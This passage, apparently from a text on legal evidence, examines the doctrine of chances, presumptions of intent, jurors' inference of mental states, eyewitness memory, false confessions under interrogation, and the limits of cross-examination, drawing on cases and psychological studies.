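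Smith stood trial in 1915 only for Mundy's murder, but the judge let the jury hear about the other two women. The jury convicted him, the appeal court upheld the ruling, and he was hanged. Lawyers call the reasoning behind the ruling the doctrine of chances. John Henry Wigmore, who invented the evidence chart, explained it with the example of a hunter whose companion's bullet narrowly misses his head. The hunter may accept that one such shot was an accident, but he will stop believing that if it keeps happening.

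To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that 1 new bride in 100,000 drowns in her bath by accident, and that 1 in a million is murdered there by her husband. After one drowning, an accident is ten times more probable than murder. Now suppose that a man who has murdered one bride for money has a 1 in 10 chance of murdering the next. The probability of three murders is then 1 in 100 million, while that of three independent accidents is 1 in 1,000 trillion, which makes murder ten million times more probable than accident.

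The reasoning resembles Roy Meadow's in the Sally Clark case, but it avoids his main mistakes. It compares the innocent explanation with murder, and Smith's brides were not related to each other, so their deaths could not share an inherited cause. It would still fail if investigators had searched for suspicious deaths with Smith already in mind, as investigators did with Lucia de Berk.

Courts treat the doctrine as an exception to the limits on character evidence, meaning evidence that someone is the kind of person who commits crimes. In American federal courts, Rule 404 bars the prosecution from using a defendant's other acts to show that he has a bad character and therefore probably committed the crime charged, because jurors might give his record too much weight or convict him for the earlier acts. The prosecution may, however, use other acts to prove intent or to rebut a claim of accident.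 English law has been more permissive since 2003 and allows some evidence that a defendant tends to commit similar crimes.

The doctrine seems to rely on reasoning about character, although its defenders argue that jurors need only ask how often such accidents happen. In the invented example, murder was the more likely explanation only on the assumption that a man who had killed one bride was much more likely than other men to kill another. Without that assumption, each drowning would still be ten times more likely to be an accident, however many brides had drowned. The prosecution could call the link between the deaths a plan rather than a character trait, which seems fair in Smith's case because he repeated a distinctive method for money. When the acts are less distinctive, such as two fights in a bar, the supposed plan is often just a character trait.

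### Natural consequences

Most people who do something deliberately intend its ordinary results. A man who fires a gun at someone's chest nearly always means to hurt him, so jurors can reasonably infer intent from the act. For many years, judges went further and told jurors that the law presumed this intent.

In November 1976 David Sandstrom, who was 18, confessed to killing Annie Jessen in Montana. Deliberate homicide required him to have killed her "purposely or knowingly", and his lawyer disputed only that element. The lawyer used testimony about Sandstrom's state of mind from two court-appointed mental health experts to argue that a personality disorder, made worse by alcohol, had prevented him from acting purposely or knowingly. The trial judge told the jurors that the law presumes people to intend "the ordinary consequences" of what they voluntarily do. The jurors convicted Sandstrom,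 and the judge sentenced him to 100 years.

The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). Montana's highest court had ruled that Sandstrom needed only to produce some evidence against the presumption. According to the opinion published by Justia, the jury had not been told this, and the question was how a reasonable juror could have understood the judge's words. A juror could have taken them as an order to find intent once the prosecution had proved a voluntary act, which would remove intent from the crime. A juror could also have thought that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked the intent, which would shift the burden of proof to the defence. Either reading would relieve the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

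Judges may still tell jurors that they *can* infer intent from an act and its likely results. The wording matters, and some judges have both permitted the inference and required it. In *Connecticut v. Johnson*, the trial judge told jurors in one sentence that intention "may be inferred" from conduct and that everyone is "conclusively presumed" to intend the natural consequences of his act.

Section 307 of Delaware's criminal code lets jurors infer a defendant's state of mind from the circumstances of the act, according to FindLaw's *Jury inference of defendant's intention, recklessness or belief*. They may consider whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have had the intention, knowledge or belief in question. The preceding section covers presumptions, such as the presumption that someone found with recently stolen goods stole them. If a judge mentions such a presumption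 to the jury, the defendant is entitled to an instruction that the state must still prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, according to FindLaw's *No conclusive presumptions; rebuttable presumptions and proof thereof*.

A careless juror who is allowed to consider what a reasonable person would have intended could convict a defendant for that person's intent rather than his own. A man charged with sexual abuse raised this objection to a similar clause in Delaware Superior Court's *State v. Herbert* (2022). Judge Charles Butler replied that jurors use the comparison to decide whether to believe a defendant's account of his own intent, and that they must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt about what he himself intended. Without the comparison, he reasoned, a defendant's own word would be nearly the only evidence. He pointed to a case almost thirty years earlier in which a judge applied the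 clause to a gymnastics teacher accused of touching two pupils sexually, and acquitted him because his testimony about his intentions left a reasonable doubt.

The comparison is least useful for a defendant like Sandstrom, whose whole defence was that his mind did not work like a reasonable person's.

### How jurors read minds

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Cognitive Psychology of Mens Rea* (2009) that legal scholars had mostly assumed, without checking, that jurors could infer mental states accurately. Drawing on psychological research, he suggested that jurors use one of two shortcuts. If the defendant seems similar to them, they imagine themselves in his situation and attribute to him what they would have thought, which Heller calls projection. If he seems different, they compare his act with their idea of a typical crime or a typical defence, which Heller calls prototyping.

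Projection works well when the juror resembles the defendant, but a juror may be wrong about that. The juror also knows how events turned out, and may find it hard to imagine not having foreseen the outcome. Prototyping fails when a genuine case is unusual. Jurors who picture self-defence as a fight between two men may doubt that a woman who killed her violent husband while he slept was afraid of him. Heller's account is plausible, and section 307 practically invites projection, but he acknowledged that applying the research to juries was speculative.

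People agree on what "intentional" means. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes an experiment by Malle and Joshua Knobe in which volunteers rated how intentional 20 different behaviours were. The ratings agreed closely, and giving half the volunteers a definition made no difference. Further experiments suggested that people call an act intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed that the act would lead to it, decided to act, was aware of what they were doing and had the necessary skill.

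To test the role of skill, researchers gave 141 students a story about a beginner at darts who hits the triple 20 on his first throw and then misses badly. Most students agreed he had wanted to hit it, but only 16% said he had done so intentionally. When he instead hit it twice in a row, 55% said even the first hit was intentional. This is much like the doctrine of chances, since a second success makes luck a worse explanation of the first.

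Knobe also found that moral disapproval affects these judgments. In a 2003 study, 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. In one version the chairman learns that the programme will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help the environment. In both, he says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally.

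The chairman's attitude was the same in both versions, and under the Model Penal Code he acted knowingly but not purposely in each. Philosophers dispute whether the difference in people's judgments is a bias or part of the ordinary meaning of "intentionally". Either way, it is a problem for courts, because defendants are on trial for causing harm and the effect will nearly always count against them. It matters most where a crime requires purpose and the defendant had only knowledge.

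### Testing the four categories

*Sorting Guilty Minds* used 30 three-sentence stories about a man named John and varied the middle sentence to make him purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless. Nine criminal law professors checked the resulting 150 scenarios and identified the intended state of mind 84% of the time.

In one experiment, 196 Americans recruited online read 30 scenarios each and rated how severely John deserved punishment, without seeing any legal definitions. On average they punished purpose most, then negligence, then blameless accidents, as the Code assumes. But they treated knowledge and recklessness much alike. The ratings for the two differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 scenarios, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Showing the definitions to other participants didn't help them distinguish the two.

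Another 201 people had the definitions in front of them and had to choose the one that fitted John. Guessing would have been correct 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Some of the confusion may come from the wording. The researchers signalled recklessness with phrases such as "very likely", which is not obviously different from "practically certain". They also admit that the reckless scenarios often said John chose to take the risk, which may have made him seem worse than someone who merely knew what would happen.

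The experiments in *Decoding Guilty Minds* came closer to what a jury does. Ginther and colleagues wrote nine stories in which John does something that is criminal only if a certain fact is true, such as carrying a bag that contains drugs. They varied the evidence of what he knew. In the version with the strongest evidence, he opens the bag and nods at the cocaine. In the version with the weakest, his uncle breaks into the car while John is asleep and hides the drugs there. Participants chose which state of mind they thought John had.

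| Evidence about John | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own conduct shows that he knew | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| He had strong grounds for suspicion | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| He had weak grounds for suspicion | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| He had taken reasonable precautions | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

People generally followed the evidence. But when the evidence was weak, 36% thought John had known or suspected the truth, and only 11% thought he was blameless. Hindsight may partly explain this, because every story ended by revealing that the incriminating fact was true.

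The later experiments are more worrying. The researchers added a sentence stating what John thought, such as that there was "a good chance" the bag contained drugs, which makes him reckless. About four in five participants convicted him under a statute that didn't mention any state of mind. When other participants read a statute that required him to act "knowingly", with the word in bold and defined underneath, the conviction rate differed by one percentage point.

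Ginther and colleagues suspect that when people already think a defendant deserves to be convicted, and the law requires knowledge, they unconsciously classify him as knowing. In a final experiment, 33% of participants classified the reckless John as knowing when the statute required knowledge, compared with 18% when they were only asked to apply the definitions. This can explain only part of the result. If about 80% convicted him again, then nearly half of all participants convicted him despite classifying him as lacking the knowledge that the crime required. They may have ignored the word "knowingly", or noticed it and disagreed with it. Real jurors may do better because, unlike these participants, they argue the case with eleven other jurors and hear a defence lawyer press the point.

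### Classifying a state of mind and detecting one

These studies don't show how often jurors are right about real defendants. *Sorting Guilty Minds* told participants what John was thinking, so they only had to classify his state of mind. The researchers point out that no witness ever testifies that a defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk". In the more realistic scenarios of *Decoding Guilty Minds*, participants did have to infer what John knew, but John was fictional, so the "best fit" answers were the researchers' own judgments about how strong the evidence was.

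The scores are still relevant to trials, because people who confuse knowledge with recklessness after reading a plain description of one of them are unlikely to tell the two apart reliably when the evidence is circumstantial, such as a wink and an unopened bag. The high scores for purpose and blamelessness show that people understand those categories, but not that they can recognise a purposeful killer who says the death was an accident.

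Malle and Nelson also distinguish defining mental states from inferring them accurately, and they call the second a formidable task. The psychologist William Ickes has tested something closer to that task. He filmed pairs of people talking, had each of them watch the recording and write down what they had been thinking at particular moments, and then asked others to guess those thoughts. Strangers typically score only about 20 out of 100. Guessing someone's passing thoughts is harder than deciding whether he meant to fire a gun. Ickes also had to trust his volunteers to report their thoughts honestly, which a defendant facing decades in prison has a strong reason not to do.

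The question of what a defendant intended or knew may not always have a right answer. The American judge Richard Posner suggested that there might be nothing to read in a criminal's mind. That is hard to believe of George Joseph Smith, who prepared each death in advance. It is more plausible when a court has to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, because a man who leaves planks on a trail may never have considered whether a crash was practically certain or merely likely. If he never did, then regardless of the judge's instructions, a jury choosing between the two is deciding how much blame he deserves.

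## Why do honest witnesses and innocent suspects give false accounts?

Much of the evidence about what a person did or intended comes from what witnesses say and what the person tells the police under questioning. Some of these people lie, but honest witnesses also remember things that didn't happen, and innocent suspects give false accounts under pressure. The way police ask questions can cause both kinds of error.

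### How a memory changes

A witness can't remember what she never took in. Most crimes happen quickly, often in bad light, and someone staring at a gun is not studying the face of the man holding it. Afterwards the memory fades, and she fills the gaps from conversations, news reports and the questions people ask her. She may recall a detail vividly but forget that she got it from a detective.

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, but 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen it, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the others.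 Most people who heard "smashed" still answered correctly, and those who didn't may have been guessing that a bad crash would break some glass. Whether a witness misremembered or guessed would make little difference in court, because the testimony would be false either way.

Repeating a question can also change the answer, because people tend to assume their first answer was wrong. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a test that measures how far people go along with leading questions and how often they change their answers after criticism. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on false confessions, reports that going along with leading questions depends mostly on how a person's memory and thinking work, while changing answers has more to do with anxiety and low self-esteem. A witness with a good memory can therefore still give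 the answer a detective seems to want.

### What makes a lineup fair

In a lineup, the police show a witness the suspect among several people they know to be innocent, called fillers. American police usually use six photographs, one of them the suspect's. A witness who picks a filler must be mistaken, so police can detect some errors with a lineup that they would miss if they showed the witness only the suspect. In studies of real cases, roughly a third of the witnesses who pick anyone pick a filler.

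The fillers in a lineup protect an innocent suspect only if they match the witness's description. A witness guessing among six plausible faces will pick the suspect one time in six. If she described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one, she will pick him nearly every time. Researchers can test a lineup by giving the description to people who never saw the crime. If these people pick the suspect much more often than chance would predict, the lineup is unfair.

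Witnesses also tend to choose whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't in the lineup, so the police should warn them that he may be absent. The officer running the lineup should not know which person is the suspect, because he may unintentionally reveal it by leaning forward when the witness looks at the suspect or by suggesting another look. The police should also have some evidence against a person before putting him in a lineup, because suspects chosen on a hunch are more often innocent, and a witness may still pick them.

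The officer should also write down how confident the witness is, in her own words, before anyone comments on her choice. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a man and told them he had gone on to shoot a guard. All 352 people then picked someone from a set of photographs that did not include him. Some were then told, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." Compared with the others, they remembered having been more certain and having had a better view. In a 2006 review of 20 such tests, with more than 2,400 participants, the average effect on remembered certainty was about 0.8 standard deviations. A typical witness who hears such a remark recalls being more certain than nearly four in five of those who hear nothing.

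### Confident witnesses

John Bass, the witness in the Collins robbery case, was unsure at the police lineup but identified Malcolm Collins at the trial. This is common in cases that turn out to be wrongful convictions. *Combating Contamination in Confession Cases* (Nirider, Tepfer and Drizin, 2012) reports that eyewitness errors were present in 76% of the first 250 American DNA exonerations. The law professor Brandon Garrett read 161 trial transcripts from such cases and found that in 57% of them the witnesses admitted they had been uncertain earlier, though almost all were sure by the time of the trial.

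In 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that a witness's confidence at the first lineup is a good guide to her accuracy if the police run the lineup properly. Psychologists used to tell courts that confidence was a poor guide, and Wixted and Wells agreed that this was true of confidence in the courtroom. A proper lineup, in their view, has only one suspect, fillers who don't make him stand out, and an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. The police also warn the witness that the culprit may be absent and record her confidence immediately. Across 15 experiments, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90% to 100% confidence were right about 97% of the time. Less confident witnesses were much less accurate.

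The 97% depends on how often the culprit is in the lineup, which in these experiments was usually half the time. At even odds, 97% implies a likelihood ratio of about 32. If police choose suspects carelessly and only one lineup in five contains the culprit, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the posterior odds are about 8 to 1. About 11% of these confident identifications would then be wrong, instead of 3%.

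Wixted and Wells thought that witnesses who had a poor view would mostly realise it and be less confident, so the few who remained highly confident would still be accurate. Some later experiments found that even highly confident witnesses made more mistakes when the viewing conditions were bad enough. A witness could also be confident and wrong in a perfectly run lineup if an innocent suspect looks unusually like the culprit, which is especially likely if the police found him by comparing faces with a security camera image. In 2022 Loftus, Garrett and two colleagues warned that courts would apply the finding on confidence and accuracy to lineups that didn't meet its conditions.

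Members of both camps, including Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett, jointly urged the police in 2021 to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. After the first lineup, the suspect's face is familiar, and the witness can't tell whether she recognizes it from the crime or from the lineup. Identifying him again in court therefore adds almost no evidence. If she was unsure at the lineup, jurors should give that doubt more weight than her certainty at trial.

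### How interrogation produces false confessions

A few innocent people confess without prompting. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. But most of the false confessions that lead to known wrongful convictions come from interrogation, and the suspects usually know they are innocent when they confess. They confess because they want to go home or sleep, or because they have decided that denial is hopeless.

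Other innocent suspects come to believe they committed the crime. In a Nebraska murder case, the police told several suspects that the evidence implicated them, and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed the memory. Four of them confessed. When DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, two still had vivid memories of the crime.

The most influential American interrogation method is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s. The investigator first interviews the suspect and looks for signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away, though these are poor indicators. If he decides that the suspect is lying, he accuses him outright, cuts off his denials and then offers a sympathetic excuse for the crime. He may end by offering a choice between two answers, neither of which is a denial, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?"

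Interrogators isolate suspects, often for hours. Most interrogations last between 30 minutes and two hours, but in 47 proven false confessions where the length was known, the average was 16.3 hours, including breaks. These interrogations may have run long partly because innocent suspects resist confessing for longer. But exhaustion also matters. In one experiment, people kept awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning.

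American police may also lie to suspects about the evidence, a practice the Supreme Court allowed in 1969. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents lying in pools of blood. For several hours he denied attacking them. Then a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and accused him. His father was actually still in a coma, and died soon afterwards. Tankleff confessed, and it took him 18 years to clear his name.

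Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence in 1996. They told students using a computer not to press a certain key, then made the computer crash and falsely accused them of pressing it. When asked to sign a confession, 48% did. When another student, secretly working with the researchers, said she had seen them press the key, 94% signed, and some came to believe they had done it.

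It is easy to press the wrong key without noticing, and nearly half the students signed before hearing any false evidence, which suggests that they didn't think it mattered much. Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, in *False Confessions*, object more generally that staged exercises with student volunteers can't reproduce the pressure of a serious criminal investigation. Later experiments met some of these objections. False evidence still worked when confessing cost money, and when the accusation was of deliberate cheating under a university honour code. In another study, researchers edited a video to show participants stealing money in a gambling game, and every participant confessed. None of these people faced prison, though. Cases like Tankleff's show that the tactic can work on someone facing prison, but experiments can't measure how often that happens.

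### Excuses and implied promises

American courts usually reject a confession if the police promised leniency in return for it, but they allow interrogators to play down the crime, which psychologists call minimisation. A detective might say that the victim provoked the suspect, or that anyone would have done the same. Kassin and Karlyn McNall gave people transcripts of a murder interrogation and found that those who read such excuses expected a lighter sentence, much as if the detective had promised one. The Reid manual attributes this expectation to wishful thinking by suspects, but these readers were not suspects and had no stake in the sentence.

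In 2005 Melissa Russano and colleagues measured how interrogation tactics affect the value of a confession as evidence. They arranged for some students to help another person with a problem meant to be solved alone, then accused both these students and innocent ones of cheating. The table shows how many guilty and innocent students confessed under each tactic, and the resulting likelihood ratio.

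| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Using both tactics nearly doubled the number of true confessions but made a confession much weaker evidence of guilt, which an investigator who judged the tactics by counting confessions would miss. If a student was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, a confession without pressure raised the probability of guilt from 50% to 88%, while a confession under both tactics raised it only to 67%.

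### Who is most at risk

Being innocent can put suspects at risk, because people with nothing to hide see little reason to stay silent. In an experiment with a mock theft, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Volbert, May and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent*, for which they questioned patients in German forensic hospitals, where courts send offenders with mental disorders or addictions. Of the 95 patients who said the police had interviewed them both when guilty and when innocent, 44% had at some point stayed silent when guilty, compared with 15% when innocent.

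Young people and people with mental impairments are especially vulnerable to confessing falsely. They may not understand their rights, and teenagers tend to give too much weight to immediate relief. A study of 873 American exonerations found that 8% of exonerated adults without a known impairment had confessed falsely, compared with 42% of exonerees under 18 and 75% of those with a mental disorder or impairment. These figures cover only people whom courts wrongly convicted and later cleared, so they don't measure how often young suspects confess falsely.

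Innocent suspects also confess for reasons other than police pressure. Of the 95 German patients, 24 said they had confessed falsely at least once, and 15 of those said they had done so to protect the person who committed the crime. Nobody checked their accounts. If they are true, gentler interrogation would not have prevented many of these confessions, though comparing the confessions with other evidence might have shown that they were false.

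### How the police contaminate a confession

Jurors find a confession more convincing if it contains details that only the culprit could know. Such details are the best evidence when the police don't know them either, as in Hans Reiser's confession, when he led the police to a grave they hadn't been able to find. But if the police already know a detail, they may have revealed it to the suspect, which is called contamination.

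A New York jury convicted 17-year-old Jeffrey Deskovic of raping and murdering a 15-year-old classmate. The police had questioned him for hours over several sessions. In one session, they turned a tape recorder on and off and recorded only 35 minutes. They said he had drawn an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that had never been made public. In his last statement, which ended with him crying on the floor in a fetal position, he reportedly said he had hit her with a Gatorade bottle. Detectives testified that they searched the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap.

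DNA tests had excluded Deskovic before the trial. The prosecutor suggested that the DNA came from a boyfriend of the victim, without investigating whether she had one, and told the jury that detectives had given Deskovic no details of the crime. He spent more than 15 years in prison before new tests matched the DNA to a convicted murderer, who then confessed. In *The Substance of False Confessions*, Garrett (2010) thinks the police most likely disclosed the details to Deskovic, perhaps without realising it. The district attorney's later inquiry also considered whether police questioning at his school had spread them.

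Garrett examined 38 false confessions exposed by DNA evidence. According to the police, 36 of them included specific details of the crime. In 27 cases detectives emphasised that the details were secret or that other evidence confirmed them. The records often don't show how the suspects learned the details, and some may have come from news reports or lucky guesses. Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice has since counted more than 100 false confessions among 455 DNA exonerations. Nearly all of these confessions included details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known.

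False confessions without details are less likely to lead to a conviction, so fewer of them end up among the exonerations, and these figures therefore don't show that nearly all false confessions are contaminated. But inside knowledge is strong evidence only if an innocent suspect would be very unlikely to have it, and he might well have it after detectives have discussed the crime with him for hours. *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015), a later study of 66 false confessions, found that 19 of the people had been convicted even though DNA tests had already excluded them.

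A confession can also change what other witnesses say. In one experiment, participants were with a woman when someone supposedly stole money from the office next door. Of those who heard that she had denied the theft, 95% continued to vouch for her, but only 45% did so after hearing that she had confessed. In another, many witnesses to a staged theft changed their identification after learning that someone else in the lineup had confessed. A jury that hears both the confession and the identification may treat them as independent, although the witness would not have picked that person without the confession.

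### Recording and better interviews

England has required the police to record interviews with suspects since the 1980s, and by early 2025 some 30 American states required it for at least some crimes. The recording has to cover every conversation with the suspect, because by the time he confesses he may have learned what to say. A court can then find out who first mentioned each detail of the crime. James Trainum, a retired American detective, discovered only by watching an old recording that he had shown a suspect evidence she later used in her false confession.

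Experiments suggest that recording also changes how detectives behave. When 61 police investigators questioned volunteers about a staged crime, those who knew they were on camera used minimisation less. When researchers told some of 122 real suspects that a camera was running and said nothing to the others, both groups spoke and confessed about equally often, although detectives often worry that a camera will stop suspects talking. Written police reports are a poor substitute for recordings. In another experiment, the reports left out many of the tactics the officers had used, and people who read them were more likely to think an innocent suspect guilty than people who read the full transcript.

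The camera should show the interrogator as well as the suspect, because viewers who see only the suspect underestimate the pressure on him. Even then, judges and jurors may fail to recognize that pressure. Christopher Tapp of Idaho confessed after five recorded lie-detector tests, each with false feedback, and spent 20 years in prison. There is good evidence that recording preserves the facts and restrains some tactics, but much less evidence that it stops courts from believing false confessions.

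Changing how police interview people may do more. After several notorious wrongful convictions, England and Wales adopted an approach called PEACE in 1992. The interviewer asks open questions to get a full account, then tests it against the evidence, without trying to force a confession. English police are not allowed to invent evidence. By early 2025, ten American states had banned police from lying to suspects who are minors. But adults are just as entitled to the truth, and the cases of Tankleff's fellow exonerees show that adults can also be fooled by a lie.

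Kassin and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled many studies to compare accusatory interrogation with this kind of information-gathering. Accusatory interrogation multiplied the odds of a false confession by 3.83 and cut the odds of a true one by almost half. Minimisation did produce more true confessions in Russano's experiment, but the experiment compared it with accusation without any tactics, not with a well-planned interview. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, so it is uncertain how much information-gathering helps in real cases.

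Open questions help witnesses too. In the cognitive interview, the witness mentally returns to the scene, describes everything she can without interruption, and may then recount the events in reverse order. Another meta-analysis found that cognitive interviews produced an average of 14 more correct details than standard interviews, with only a small increase in errors.

Investigators can also hold back what they know until the suspect has given his account. In experiments, this made guilty people contradict the evidence more often but had almost no effect on innocent people. It also helps investigators test for inside knowledge, because a suspect who describes the weapon before anyone has mentioned it can't have learned about it from the interviewer.

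## Does cross-examination expose false testimony?

In an American or English trial, a witness first answers questions from the side that called her. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines her, hoping to get answers that help his own case and to give jurors reasons to doubt the rest of her testimony. John Henry Wigmore, the law professor who invented the evidence chart, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He conceded that lawyers often abused it and that in some ways it had taken the place of medieval torture.

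### The right to confront a witness

In 1603 an English court tried Sir Walter Raleigh for treason, largely on the written accusation of his supposed accomplice, Lord Cobham. Raleigh demanded that Cobham repeat the accusation to his face, expecting Cobham to take it back. The judges refused, and the jury convicted Raleigh. The US Constitution now gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In a brief for *Crawford v. Washington*, the US Department of Justice traced this right to the wish to stop convictions based on written statements from witnesses whom nobody had cross-examined.

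Michael Crawford claimed self-defence after stabbing a man who had allegedly tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. Sylvia didn't testify, so the prosecution played the jury a recording of her police interview, which cast doubt on whether the man had reached for a weapon first. Washington's highest court thought her statement reliable and upheld the conviction, but the US Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2004. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution requires courts to assess reliability in one particular way, "by testing in the crucible of cross-examination" (quoted by Justia). He pointed out that a detective had asked Sylvia whether the man did anything to fight back, which assumed that Crawford had attacked first; a defence lawyer could have asked her who moved first.

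The ruling guarantees defendants cross-examination, whether or not it works. The law professor Jules Epstein observes that judges tend to assume it does, and treat it as both necessary and sufficient protection against bad evidence.

### How a lawyer traps a witness

In *The Art of Cross-Examination*, the New York lawyer Francis Wellman (1903) distinguished discrediting a witness from discrediting her testimony, because an honest person can be wrong. A cross-examiner may ask how well she could see, whether she gains anything from the verdict, and why she told the police something different. He mostly asks leading questions, which suggest their own answer, because an open question would let her explain herself.

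A cross-examiner who has a fact that contradicts a witness gets her to commit to her account before he reveals it. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois, defended William Armstrong against a charge of murder. A witness, Charles Allen, said he had seen Armstrong strike the victim at about eleven at night, from some 150 feet away. Lincoln had him repeat that the moon was bright and high in the sky, then produced an almanac showing that it had been low and about an hour from setting. The jury acquitted Armstrong. If Lincoln had begun with the almanac, Allen could have said that a low moon gave enough light. The almanac proved Allen wrong only about the moon, which an honest witness might misremember, but Allen had explained that he could see because of the moonlight.

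Contradictions between a witness's own statements are weaker evidence of lying, though people rely on them heavily. Honest memories vary from one telling to the next, while a liar can memorize a story and repeat it. According to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, inconsistency between interviews indicates deception only if the interviewer asks questions that make the story hard to repeat.

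Two liars have a harder task than one, because their stories have to match. In the Catholic and Orthodox versions of the Book of Daniel, two elders threaten to accuse Susanna of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses, and they testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree in her garden. The assembly condemns her to death. Daniel then has the elders separated and asks each which tree it was. One says a mastic, which is little more than a shrub, and the other says an oak.

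To see how much this was worth, suppose the garden had ten kinds of tree and the elders had invented the scene without choosing one. They would name different trees nine times out of ten. If honest witnesses would disagree only one time in ten, the disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of invention. The question could also have gone against Susanna, since agreement would have had a ratio of 9 in favour of the accusation. If the elders had settled on an oak beforehand, however, their agreement would have been worthless, and Daniel would have needed to ask about something else. (In the story he calls the first elder a liar before he has heard from the second, which is not good practice.)

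Witnesses also have to be separated early. American federal judges keep most witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify if either side asks, but by then the witnesses may have been talking to each other for months.

### Judging a witness by her manner

American judges commonly tell jurors to consider a witness's manner as well as her words. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without special equipment or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

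A judgment that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Nearly all such experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the same data to examine the effects of this balance. If only one statement in ten were a lie, an observer who judged a statement to be a lie would be right about 12% of the time. Police officers and judges detect lies no better than students do.

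People who watched silent video were worse at detecting lies than people who read a transcript, and those who could see and hear the speaker were not significantly better than the readers. So there is little reason to think that jurors need to see a witness's face to judge her honesty, though her presence still lets a lawyer question her. Most of the lies in these experiments were minor. Higher stakes may not make lies easier to detect, because Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, and innocent defendants also badly want to be believed.

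*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found evidence that people struggle to detect lies more because liars and truth-tellers behave similarly than because people look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. Teaching jurors better signs would therefore achieve little. Interviewers would do more good by asking questions that liars and truth-tellers answer differently.

### Holding evidence back

The strategic use of evidence is an interviewing technique that tries to expose lies by withholding at first what the police know. Suppose someone has stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and a suspect's fingerprints are on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at once, the thief can say he moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. If the interviewer first asks for a full account, and then asks whether he touched any bags, the thief has a reason to say no. An innocent customer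 who moved the briefcase has no reason to hide it, although he may have forgotten.

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the technique named in the title with 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the technique correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in 85% of interviews, compared with 56% for the others, although both groups had the same evidence.

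Supporters, including *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), still quote the 85% figure, but it comes from one small experiment, and other results are less impressive. In a later experiment, five police officers interviewed 150 people who had played a computer game as either terrorists or builders. When the officers kept all the evidence until the end, they recognised 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth-tellers, no better than when they disclosed it at the start. When they revealed it piece by piece during the interview, they recognised 67% of the liars and 74% of the truth-tellers. The best time to reveal evidence is evidently less clear than the first experiment suggested, and five officers are too few to settle it.

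### Witnesses who believe what they say

A mistaken eyewitness isn't lying, so cross-examination has no invented story or motive to expose. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) point out that Wigmore was thinking of liars when he praised cross-examination. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport, then a lineup with or without him. They kept equal numbers of correct and mistaken witnesses and told half of each group, "Good job! You got the guy." All the witnesses then testified on camera and were cross-examined about whether anyone had told them they were right.

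Under cross-examination, every witness who had heard the remark admitted hearing it, and 92% of them eventually accepted that it might have affected their testimony. But when another 128 people watched the recordings, those who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling correct witnesses from mistaken ones than those who didn't.

| What the witness heard after the lineup | Correct witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed | Likelihood ratio |
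|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 33% | 2.2 |
| "Good job! You got the guy" | 68% | 57% | 1.2 |

Only 64 people saw the cross-examination, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, it isn't surprising that the admissions didn't help, because correct witnesses had heard the same remark and made the same admissions. Knowing that a witness might have been influenced didn't show whether she had picked the right man.

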